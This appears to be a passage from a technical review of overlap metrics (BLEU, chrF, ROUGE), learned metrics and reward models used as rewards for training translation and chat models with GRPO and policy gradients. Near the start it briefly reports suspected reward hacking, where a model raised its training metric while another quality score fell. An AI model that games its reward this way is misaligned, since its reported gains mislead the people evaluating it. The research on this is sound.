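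The gains were uneven, however. They were largest for Traditional Chinese, where the models started out weakest, while the smaller model gained only 0.10 points in Arabic. For Yoruba, the larger model's chrF++ score rose by 0.12 while its COMET-22 score fell, which the researchers suspect was reward hacking. COMETKiwi was also less reliable for Yoruba when they tested it on translations of known quality. The quality of a learned metric depends on the human ratings used to train it, and some languages have few, whereas BLEU needs a reference but no ratings.

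Some recent papers still use overlap rewards. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) trained a model for legal translation with ChrF as the only measure of quality, and *Translation with Thought* (2026) tried BLEU, COMET, COMETKiwi and two mixtures as alternative rewards.

### Learned metrics and reward models

A metric trained on human ratings and a reward model both take a text and return a number predicting human approval. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that they are the same kind of object, and that two research communities have studied it largely without reading each other's work. Gehrmann sees scope as the main difference. A metric usually covers one task, while a reward model has to score almost anything a chatbot might write, including refusals that may or may not be justified.

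To measure the separation between the two fields, Gehrmann examined the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models.

The two lines of research also developed in parallel. Researchers on text generation moved from BLEU to BLEURT, tested BLEURT against human judges and then tried it as a reward. Researchers on human feedback began with games and robotics and reached summarisation in 2020 with Stiennon and colleagues. That team compared its reward models with ROUGE but not with any of the newer metrics of meaning, so the comparison shows that a learned score beats an overlap metric but doesn't test whether a reward model beats a learned metric.

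The mathematics supports Gehrmann's view. The ranking version of COMET learns from pairs of a better and a worse translation, which is the data a Bradley–Terry reward model needs. BLEURT learns from absolute ratings, but the difference matters less in training with GRPO, which ignores any constant added to all the scores in a group. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) brought metrics and reward models even closer in *Remedy-R*. Their metric is a language model that writes an analysis of a translation and then a score from 0 to 100. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 60,000 pairs from human ratings. They rewarded it when it ranked a pair as people had, and gave a larger reward when its scores were also close to theirs.

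Gehrmann's own experiment partly supports the claim that reward-model researchers overlook useful metrics. He tested the 2022 version of COMETKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, on the difficult translation pairs in a reward-model benchmark. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher, so guessing would score 50%.

| Direction | COMETKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
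| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

The small metric clearly outperformed the others in one translation direction, roughly tied for first in another and did much worse than the best in Chinese-to-English. It was compared with general language models used as judges, not networks trained as reward models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Still, this three-year-old metric is small enough to run on every output during training, which is a practical advantage for a reward.

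If Gehrmann is right, a learned metric used in place of BLEU is a specialised reward model and should be open to the same failures. Li and colleagues' reward model ranked 99.5% of its pairs correctly, but the translator trained with it still learned the wrong behaviour. BLEURT and COMET have some protection against that mistake because their ratings cover translations from many systems, so recognising one system's style does not help much. Where the metric takes a reference, comparing the output with it adds some protection. Gehrmann notes that metrics without references have improved but still agree with people less than metrics with them, so moving to reference-free rewards means giving up some of that agreement.

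He also warns against using the same model to both train and evaluate a system. The TranslateGemma team trained on MetricX-24 and then reported better MetricX-24 scores for all 55 language pairs it tested. For English to German, the predicted error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19. But when professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations from a different test set, the new model scored slightly worse than its predecessor (2.3 versus 2.2, where lower is better).

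## The case that BLEU is enough when the references are good

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to handle chatbot requests with BLEU as the only reward, mostly against a single reference, and came close to the results of a modern reward model. Textbook advice on BLEU is more cautious. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, recommends it only where several diverse references exist and good outputs vary little. Chatbot requests hardly fit that description, since there are many ways to write a good cover letter or bedtime story.

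They accept that earlier training on BLEU was often unstable and produced poor text. But they attribute their own results to stronger base models (models trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants), better references and a better algorithm, GRPO. If they are right, BLEU was only partly responsible for the earlier problems.

BLEU is attractive in practice because references are cheap. A reward model needs many human preferences, whereas a strong language model can write references on demand. Chang and colleagues paid about $350 for four commercial models to write references for 50,000 prompts.

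### BLEU and the votes of chatbot users

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked whether people prefer the answers with higher BLEU scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers to the same request. The researchers took 889 of these comparisons, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. Nine language models wrote references for the same requests. The researchers then counted how often users had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

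| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

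The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which is lower than the smaller model's score. The results section reports the two side by side, so the 75.6% is almost certainly an error. Using the results section's figures, BLEU with five references trails the larger reward model by 3.4 points, or about 30 of 889 comparisons.

This is much better than ROUGE did in summarisation, where it fell to chance as the policy improved. The task was easier, though, because Arena users mostly compare different chatbots, which can differ a lot in ability, rather than two outputs of the same model. The answers also dated from 2023, while the five references came from much newer models, so closeness to a reference was a good sign of quality. GRPO has to rank several answers from one model, and the Arena result is weaker evidence of how well BLEU does that.

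### What makes a reference useful

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Arena, but its references agreed less with users. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, the correlation between this difference in length and agreement with users was −0.78.

Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the useful matches. The brevity penalty offers a more direct explanation, since BLEU ignores unmatched n-grams in the reference. Suppose one answer is 20% longer than the other. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as the shorter answer, the penalty multiplies the two scores by 0.030 and 0.064, which by itself more than doubles the longer answer's score relative to the shorter one's. If the reference is 1.6 times as long, the factors are 0.55 and 0.72, and the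 advantage is about 30%. BLEU therefore partly measures length when the reference is very long. Length has some value here, because neither the brevity penalty nor n-gram precision agreed well with users on its own.

Extra references help because an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them, and because the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output, so one overly long reference does little harm. In the committee example, the faithful paraphrase "on friday the panel passed the budget" had an unsmoothed BLEU of zero. Adding a second reference, "on friday the panel approved the budget", raises it to 0.49. The paraphrase then only ties with the candidate that has "plan" in place of "budget", which still scores 0.49.

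### Why BLEU and a reward model agree with users more often together

The researchers also standardised BLEU and the reward model's score over all the examples, then averaged the two. With a single Claude reference, this average agreed with users more often than either score did alone.

Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score can rank answers better than either alone only if the two make mistakes on different pairs. When they disagree on a pair, the average follows whichever score gives the larger difference. If the reward model scores the worse answer 0.3 standard deviations higher and BLEU scores the better answer 0.9 higher, the average ranks the better answer first.

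BLEU and reward models probably make different mistakes because they use different information. In one of the examples, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference had a heading for each language and gave the figure as 6.1 billion. BLEU gave a higher score to the answer that shared the headings and the "6.1". A reward model isn't given the reference, so it can only judge the figure from what it learned in training, but it can give a high score to a good answer that is worded quite unlike the reference.

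When Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 18,219 comparisons sorted by type of request, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did badly on mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that it does badly on mathematics because equivalent expressions are often written differently, such as 1/2 and 0.5. BLEU also gives the final answer no special weight. A 200-token solution that copies the reference except for a wrong number at the very end scores 0.995, while a correct solution by another method may share little with the reference except that number.

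### Training on BLEU alone

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts with references from Tulu 3, an open collection of training data. Most of the prompts were writing tasks. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The base model answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 whose answers had the lowest BLEU.

They then ran GRPO for one pass through these prompts, with eight answers per prompt and BLEU against the Tulu 3 reference as the reward. In other runs, the reward was either the 8-billion-parameter reward model's score or a random number between 0 and 1. They also ran supervised training on the references, once for a single pass and once for 1,250 steps, the same number as GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B was too weak to start from directly, so they first gave it supervised training on all 50,000 prompts.

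The table gives averages over four benchmarks of chatbot requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
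| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The larger Qwen model improved by 10.3 points with BLEU as the reward and 11.6 with the reward model. Most of that gap came from one benchmark, MT-Bench, where the reward model scored 76.8 and BLEU 70.8. BLEU was slightly ahead on two of the other three. The smaller Qwen model improved by only 3.7 points with BLEU, compared with 6.1 with the reward model. On Llama, BLEU was slightly better, but neither reward improved the model much.

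The models trained with BLEU showed no sign of the collapse that Paulus and colleagues saw with ROUGE. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, where a single reference should be most limiting, the larger Qwen model's score rose from 51.3 to 66.7 with BLEU and to 67.2 with the reward model.

The choice of training prompts mattered a great deal. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 when trained on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 when trained on a random selection and 33.4 when trained on the easiest ones, which is slightly worse than no training. One likely reason is that the base model often failed to answer the prompt. Asked for headlines about renewable energy, it produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean in the middle. When one answer in a group addresses the request and another doesn't, even a crude count of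 words shared with the reference will tell them apart. On easy prompts, all eight answers may already be sensible, and GRPO then magnifies differences in BLEU that mean little.

Chang and colleagues stress that BLEU is up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model's score, but this saved little time in these runs. One pass through 5,000 prompts produces 40,000 answers, which the reward model would need about 26 minutes to score at 0.039 seconds each. Not having to collect preferences and train a reward model saves more, though the researchers used one that was already available.

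### Stronger writers did not always give better references

The researchers also trained the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different sources.

| Source of references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Five references (Tulu 3 and four models) | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
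| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from Gemini, the highest-ranked of these models, brought almost no improvement over the starting score of 34.3. Those from Llama, by far the smallest, did nearly as well as Claude's. Length is again a plausible explanation. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, and the model in training could write at most 512, so it could not match the length of a typical reference. A good reference for BLEU therefore has to be a length the policy can produce, as well as correct and well written.

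Training with five references also gave slightly worse results than training with the Tulu 3 references alone, although the five had given the best agreement with users. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between a reference model's agreement with users and the results of training on its references, and call this moderately strong. With five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than half the time.

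Combining BLEU with the reward model didn't help in training either. The combination scored 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU and 44.1 for the reward model on the same number of prompts. BERTScore with five references scored 44.2. Differences of about a point may just be variation between runs, but a reward that agrees with people more often did not produce a better model here. In Lin and colleagues' work on metaphor translation, by contrast, only the combination clearly helped.

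### Factual claims and human readers

Chang and colleagues tested whether training on BLEU makes answers less accurate, as critics of overlap metrics would expect. They used VeriScore, a program that extracts the factual claims from an answer and checks each against web search results. If the search results support $S$ of an answer's $C$ claims, its precision is $S/C$ and its recall is $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is a typical number of claims for that set of questions. The score combines the two, so a model can't do well by making one safe claim. The table gives the scores of the larger Qwen model, with precision in brackets.

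| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 (57.2) | 60.7 (56.0) | 60.5 (63.9) |
| LongFact | 81.6 (82.6) | 87.0 (81.6) | 89.0 (84.9) |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 (48.4) | 50.5 (45.0) | 54.2 (49.4) |

The model trained on BLEU had the highest precision on all three sets. This is reasonable evidence that a BLEU reward need not harm accuracy. Names, dates and figures are among the words most likely to match a good reference, so getting them right raises the BLEU score somewhat.

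VeriScore, however, checks only whether claims have support, not whether they answer the question. Its verdicts are also noisy. In one sample answer from the model trained on BLEU, about the Japanese supercentenarian Kane Tanaka, it extracted two slightly different wordings of the claim that she had lived through the Great Depression, and marked one as supported and the other as unsupported. The answer also got her date of birth wrong. The supervised model's low FreshQA score mostly reflects its short answers, since its precision was higher than that of the model trained with the reward model.

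In the human evaluation, two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen models trained on BLEU and on the reward model, without knowing which model had written which answer. Both annotators had co-written the paper, but they had not helped to set up the comparison or seen the outputs before. One judged the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

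"At least as good" includes ties, so these figures overstate how well the BLEU model did. Together the annotators preferred the reward model's answer 96 times, and chose the BLEU model's answer or called a tie 144 times. At least 57 of those 144 were ties, because both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 pairs, so the BLEU model won at most 87 times. In those 63 pairs, the annotators' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two models may well be about equally good, but the test was too small and the annotators disagreed too often to show it with any precision.

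### Imitation by another route

BLEU is highest when the output copies the reference. Over half of the Tulu 3 references came from language models, mostly stronger than the models being trained. Training on BLEU may therefore be just an indirect way to imitate stronger models.

The random reward is a useful control because some Qwen models had improved at mathematics even with random rewards, apparently because reinforcement learning can bring out abilities a model already has, whatever the reward. Here random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one clearly worse, so the gains from BLEU depended on its scores. But this control doesn't show how much of BLEU's information the model needed. Chang and colleagues did not test a reward for answers in the right language and of about the right length, which might have recovered a good part of the gain.

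The supervised runs are a tougher comparison for BLEU. With as many steps as GRPO, supervised training beat BLEU on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points, and tied with it on Llama. The researchers point out that this comparison is not exactly even, because these supervised runs went through the references several times. After one pass, supervised training was well behind BLEU on the larger Qwen model, which on its own would suggest that reinforcement learning gets more out of the same references. But supervised training takes less compute per step, because the model doesn't have to write eight answers to each prompt. On benchmark scores alone, there was little reason to prefer BLEU to more supervised training on the same texts.

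But the resulting models differed. Supervised training gave the larger Qwen model longer and more repetitive answers than training on BLEU did, at least after one pass. When trained on BLEU, the larger model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 52%, although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. With the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!". Neither habit can come from copying the references. GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes, and an extra word at the start of a long answer barely lowers its BLEU score, so a habit that happens to appear in good answers can spread.

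*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) added the reference itself to the group of outputs in GRPO, which makes the imitation explicit. This improved speech translation with a BLEU reward but worsened answers to questions about recordings. The model had already learned to translate speech, while the question task was new to it. The study also compared BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for question answering. BLEU gave the best average over all the metrics, but optimising one metric usually lowered the others.

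Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, got a reward from good texts without comparing any words. They fine-tuned a model on half of a collection of good writing, then used the fine-tuned model's own probabilities to score outputs on the other half's prompts. Rewarding high probability alone favours stock phrases, so they added a correction for each token:

$$r = \log \pi_s + k\,(1-\pi_s)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_b}$$

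Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi_b$ are the token's probabilities after and before fine-tuning, and $k$ and $\lambda$ were 3 and 2. The last factor is large for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the middle one removes the bonus when a token is almost certain. On a test of long-form writing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 74.7 to 83.1 with fine-tuning and to 86.3 with this reward. Reinforcement learning can apparently improve on supervised fine-tuning, although the comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on both halves of the data.

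### A comparison with a stronger recipe

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared the models that Chang and colleagues had released with its own, which learned from a reward model and planned each answer before writing it. On four chat and writing benchmarks, the Llama model trained on BLEU averaged 11.6, and the paper's counterpart averaged 24.0. For the larger Qwen model, the averages were 19.7 and 30.2, but the four scores printed for the paper's counterpart average 35.3, so one of those figures is probably a misprint. The BLEU model scored higher only on the newer version of ArenaHard, by 12.8 to 10.8.

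The study concludes that a strong reward model is the better signal. That may be true, but the two recipes also used different prompts, and only one involved planning. When Chang and colleagues made their own model reason before answering, its average fell from 45.3 to 38.6. The training algorithm can matter even more. The same planning recipe with PPO, an older algorithm, left the Qwen model with an average of about −6 on these benchmarks, one of which is scored from −100 to 100. This fits Chang and colleagues' suspicion that some of the failures blamed on BLEU had other causes.

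### Long answers with weaker references

Chang also co-wrote a paper that is much less favourable to overlap rewards, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced PrefBERT, a learned metric with 150 million parameters. PrefBERT reads a reference and an answer together and predicts a human rating of the answer from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It was trained on 19,000 rated answers.

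They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models with four rewards: PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The prompts asked for explanations, advice and other long answers. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings, with the percentage rated 4 or higher in brackets.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
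| None (starting model) | 3.21 (39%) | 3.59 (53%) |
| Supervised | 2.57 (15%) | 2.59 (14%) |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 (9%) | 3.37 (41%) |
| BERTScore | 2.47 (7%) | 3.49 (48%) |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 (65%) | 3.98 (71%) |
| Reward model | 3.79 (66%) | 3.99 (72%) |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse. PrefBERT roughly matched a reward model 20 times its size, and human raters preferred its results to those from the older metrics.

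The supervised runs help explain why this result differs from the BLEU results. Supervised training on the references improved the models in the earlier experiments but caused a steep drop here. The references were answers from Reddit, outputs of an older OpenAI model and passages from web documents, while the starting models had already been fully trained as assistants. By GPT-4's standards, the models wrote better answers than the references, so a reward for resembling the references pushed them toward worse answers. This supports Chang and colleagues' condition that the references must be good. It also suggests a simple test of the references, because if supervised training on them makes a model worse, an overlap reward probably will too.

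PrefBERT got good results from the same weak references, presumably because an answer can earn a high rating without resembling them. This is an advantage over BLEU where better references are hard to get. *InternReviewer &amp; InternAdvocate* (2026) also uses a learned scorer, POLAR, which compares an output with a reference, to train models to write peer reviews. It criticises BLEU and ROUGE for matching only surface wording.

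Li, Chang and colleagues did not use BLEU as a reward, so their results count against it only by analogy with ROUGE-L, which had agreed with Arena users about as often as BLEU had. A more direct test would train a model that already works well as an assistant, using BLEU against references better than its own answers. Neither study did this, and this case matters most for current models because such references become harder to find as the policy improves.

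## Whether the model learns from the reward

BLEU can rise after training on BLEU even if the model has learned nothing new about translation, because training may only make the model favor the words it already thought most likely. Suppose a translation model has written "the committee approved the" and gives "budget" a probability of 0.5, "plan" 0.3 and "law" 0.2. Squaring these numbers and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Samples from this sharper distribution contain "budget" more often, so they score higher wherever the model's first choice is right, although the model has learned nothing about the sentence. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the distribution, the choice between BLEU, a learned metric and a mixture matters much less than the advocates of each suppose.

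### Why unlikely words rarely gain

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argued that much of the gain in translation came from sharpening. With a policy gradient, the model learns only about words it samples. Translation systems typically drew 1 to 20 samples at a time and went through the data at most 100 times. Pretraining had already concentrated the probability on a few words, and a word with probability 0.001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 draws.

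Even with unlimited samples, unlikely words gain slowly. The model turns a score $\theta_j$ for each word into a probability $P_j = e^{\theta_j}/\sum_k e^{\theta_k}$. If word $j$ earns reward $r_j$, the expected reward $\bar r = \sum_k P_k r_k$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_j} = P_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

so the push on a word is proportional to the probability it already has.

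Choshen and colleagues simulated this with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting scores from a trained translation model. The reward was 2 for the correct word, 1 for the ten words that were likeliest at the start, and 0 for all others. Suppose the correct word starts with a probability of 0.01 and the ten likeliest words share 0.89, with 0.5 on one of them. The average reward is then 0.91. The correct word's score grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.09, or about 0.011, while the likeliest word's score grows at 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.045. The gap between them keeps widening until the unrewarded words have almost no probability left and the average reward passes 1.

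In what Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect, words that were already likely gain probability early in training, even if they are not the best. They tracked the effect through the probability of the most likely word, the total probability of the ten most likely words, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is.

In the simulation, the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. If it had started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number in a full training run. The simulation was easier than real training in that the reward had no noise and every step used the same context. But it left out the sharing of parameters between contexts, which can let a real network apply what it learns from one sentence to another.

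### A constant reward in place of BLEU

The researchers then trained a real German–English system. To reward each word, they sampled 20 ways of finishing the sentence and averaged their BLEU scores. The entropy of the model's word choices fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. After training, the model ranked more of the reference's words first and fewer second, with little consistent change at lower ranks. This fits the simulation. It also leaves many errors uncorrected, because the reference's word ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where the original model's first choice was wrong.

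When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for everything, BLEU rose to 30.72, almost exactly as much.

A constant reward should not change the model on average, since $r_j - \bar r$ is zero for every word. But each update raises the probability of the word the model sampled, which is usually one that was already likely. Unlikely words cause larger changes when they are sampled, which balances this out in the long run, but a real run contains few such samples. In the simulation, one step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. The researchers also found that the translation system stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero. Subtracting a baseline normally speeds up learning, so they took this as another sign that the BLEU scores were not causing the improvement.

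They also proved that minimum risk training, which rescales the probabilities within a set of samples, does not maximise the expected reward. In their example, which has three outputs and a single parameter, the expected reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but the method settles near 0.295. The proof is sound, but the expected reward is 0.560 at that point and 0.563 at the maximum, so the example gives little reason to avoid the method. In simulations, minimum risk training caused less peakiness but had the same trouble with words initially ranked third or lower.

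The constant-reward result casts serious doubt on whether small gains in BLEU show that the model learned from the reward. Sharpening seems less likely to explain larger gains, such as the seven points that Shen and colleagues reported on Chinese–English.

### Gains that depended on the reward

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that Choshen and colleagues had tested a case with little left to learn. They used BLEU rewards to train two German–English models on IWSLT14, a collection of transcribed talks. One model had already learned from the same talks, and the other had only seen the more formal text of WMT15. They ran each experiment three times. The last column gives the average change in the probability of the reference's word for the model new to the talks.

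| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Reference word, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | −0.123 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 | +0.095 |
| BLEU, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | +0.098 |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | +0.103 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | +0.126 |
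| Supervised training on the references | – | 29.38 | – |

In the new domain, the constant reward made the model peakier than BLEU did, raising the average probability of the top word by 0.52 compared with 0.40, but it made the reference's word less likely. At the learning rate used for the other runs, the model got worse, so the table gives the starting model's score. At a rate ten times lower, it gained only 0.09. Sharpening alone evidently could not adapt the model, whereas minimum risk training achieved about three quarters of the supervised gain without showing the model a reference.

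The scale of the reward also mattered. Subtracting a running average from the reward, so that training makes below-average translations less likely, added almost two BLEU points in the new domain. Rescaling the rewards raised BLEU by 0.9 points and left the model slightly less peaky, which is good evidence that BLEU can rise without the model becoming peakier.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make unlikely words more common in the samples. In the same-domain runs, a temperature of 1.2 moved more of the reference's words out of the lowest ranks, but BLEU scores did not improve. In the new domain, BLEU was 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8 and 21.58 at 1.2, and the lower temperature also produced the peakier model. Peakiness may therefore have contributed to some gains, even if it cannot explain them all.

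The two studies' results still differ for training on familiar data. A constant reward raised BLEU by 0.41 points in Choshen and colleagues' study and by 0.01 in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. The studies used different models, learning rates and ways of computing the reward, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also measured success only in BLEU, so they showed that the model learned to raise BLEU, but not that it learned to translate better.

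A follow-up from Choshen's group suggests that vocabulary size is part of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) cut the target vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000. Minimum risk training then added 0.8 to 1.6 BLEU points in four language pairs, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 with the large vocabulary. It also moved the reference's tokens up from much lower ranks. However, the small-vocabulary models had started 1.4 to 3.2 points behind, so they had more room to improve. Even after reinforcement learning, they scored below the large-vocabulary models trained without it.

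### One score for a whole sentence

A model might also fail to learn from BLEU because the reward is noisy. The model gets one score for the complete sentence, and the policy gradient applies it to every word. If 20 words contributed equally and independently to the score, the random variation from the other 19 would be about 4.4 times as large as the effect of any one word. Averaging about 19 samples would reduce the noise to the size of that effect.

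Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the usual remedies on larger models. One is reward shaping, which credits each word with the change in BLEU when it joins the sentence. The update for word $t$ uses the sum of these changes from that word onwards. All the intermediate scores cancel, leaving

$$\text{BLEU}(\hat y_{1\ldots m}) - \text{BLEU}(\hat y_{1\ldots t-1})$$

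for a translation $\hat y$ of $m$ words. Take the sentence "the committee approved the plan on friday", whose reference has "budget" in place of "plan". With add-one smoothing, the full sentence scores 0.59 and its first four words score 0.47. Shaping therefore gives "plan" a reward of 0.12 instead of 0.59. If the model had written "budget" and finished correctly, that word would have received 0.53 instead of 1.

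The results below are BLEU scores averaged over at least five runs. The researchers first compared two ways of choosing which translations to score: random sampling, and beam search, which keeps only the most probable candidates.

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| BLEU reward, beam search | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
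| BLEU reward, random sampling | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Sampling with shaping | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Sampling with shaping and a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
| Sampling with shaping and next-word loss | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

Shaping made almost no difference, and neither did a baseline predicted by a small network. The formula suggests that the results were so similar because shaping is in effect another baseline. It subtracts an amount that depends only on the earlier words, so the gap between "budget" and "plan" in the example is 0.41 with or without it.

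Wu, Tian and colleagues concluded that the noise was smaller than they had expected, probably because the model concentrates its probability on similar translations. Choshen and colleagues blamed the same concentration for poor exploration. This concentration would also explain why random sampling beat beam search. A baseline helped Kiegeland and Kreutzer's model much more in a new domain, where many of its samples were poor and training had to steer it away from them.

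Mixing in the next-word loss at a weight of 0.3 helped more than shaping or the baseline did. This loss directly raises the probability of the reference's next word, even when that word is too unlikely to be sampled. Some of the final gain may therefore have come from the references themselves and not from their BLEU scores.

### What still holds for large models trained with GRPO

The constant-reward effect cannot occur in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, which leaves zero when all the rewards are identical. GRPO also makes below-average samples less likely, much like the settings that worked best for Kiegeland and Kreutzer. Large pretrained models are also more often nearly right, and Choshen and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to work in that case.

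But GRPO still learns only from what the model samples, so the reward can rank the model's translations but cannot supply words that it never tries. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) used chrF, an overlap metric, as the reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on a language the model did not know. With a dictionary, example translations and grammar passages in the prompt, the reward reached 0.68. Without them, it levelled off near 0.29 within about 50 steps, close to where it had started.

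Larger groups help somewhat, since an output with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight and 47% of groups of 64. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which trained on an average of BLEU and chrF++, used groups of 64 and a variant of GRPO designed to preserve exploration. With a graded reward like BLEU, GRPO also gives a positive advantage to the least bad of several bad translations. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that reinforcing such failed outputs narrows the model's range of outputs too early.

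Most of the recent evidence on sharpening comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Researchers there use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models did better than the original models on the first attempt, but worse when both had many attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's did not close the gap.

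Yue and colleagues did find new abilities in models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions. Even when a stronger model writes the references, a BLEU reward only measures how well the student's own attempts match them, whereas supervised learning trains the student on every phrase.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found something close to the peakiness effect in GRPO itself. They trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with 32 attempts per theorem. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest ones. When they reduced the reward for the likelier correct proofs by up to 25% and took two optimisation steps per batch, the number of training theorems solved rose from 7,860 to 8,065 out of 9,600, so this weakness is at least partly due to the training recipe.

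Sharpening a model's existing skills can also make longer problems solvable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that a model solves a five-step problem only 0.24% of the time if it gets each step right 30% of the time, but 17% of the time if it gets each step right 70% of the time. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and found that problems of two to five steps became solvable. The same arithmetic applies to BLEU's four-word runs. If the model picks each matching word 50% of the time, the whole run matches 6% of the time, and at 80% per word it matches 41% of the time.

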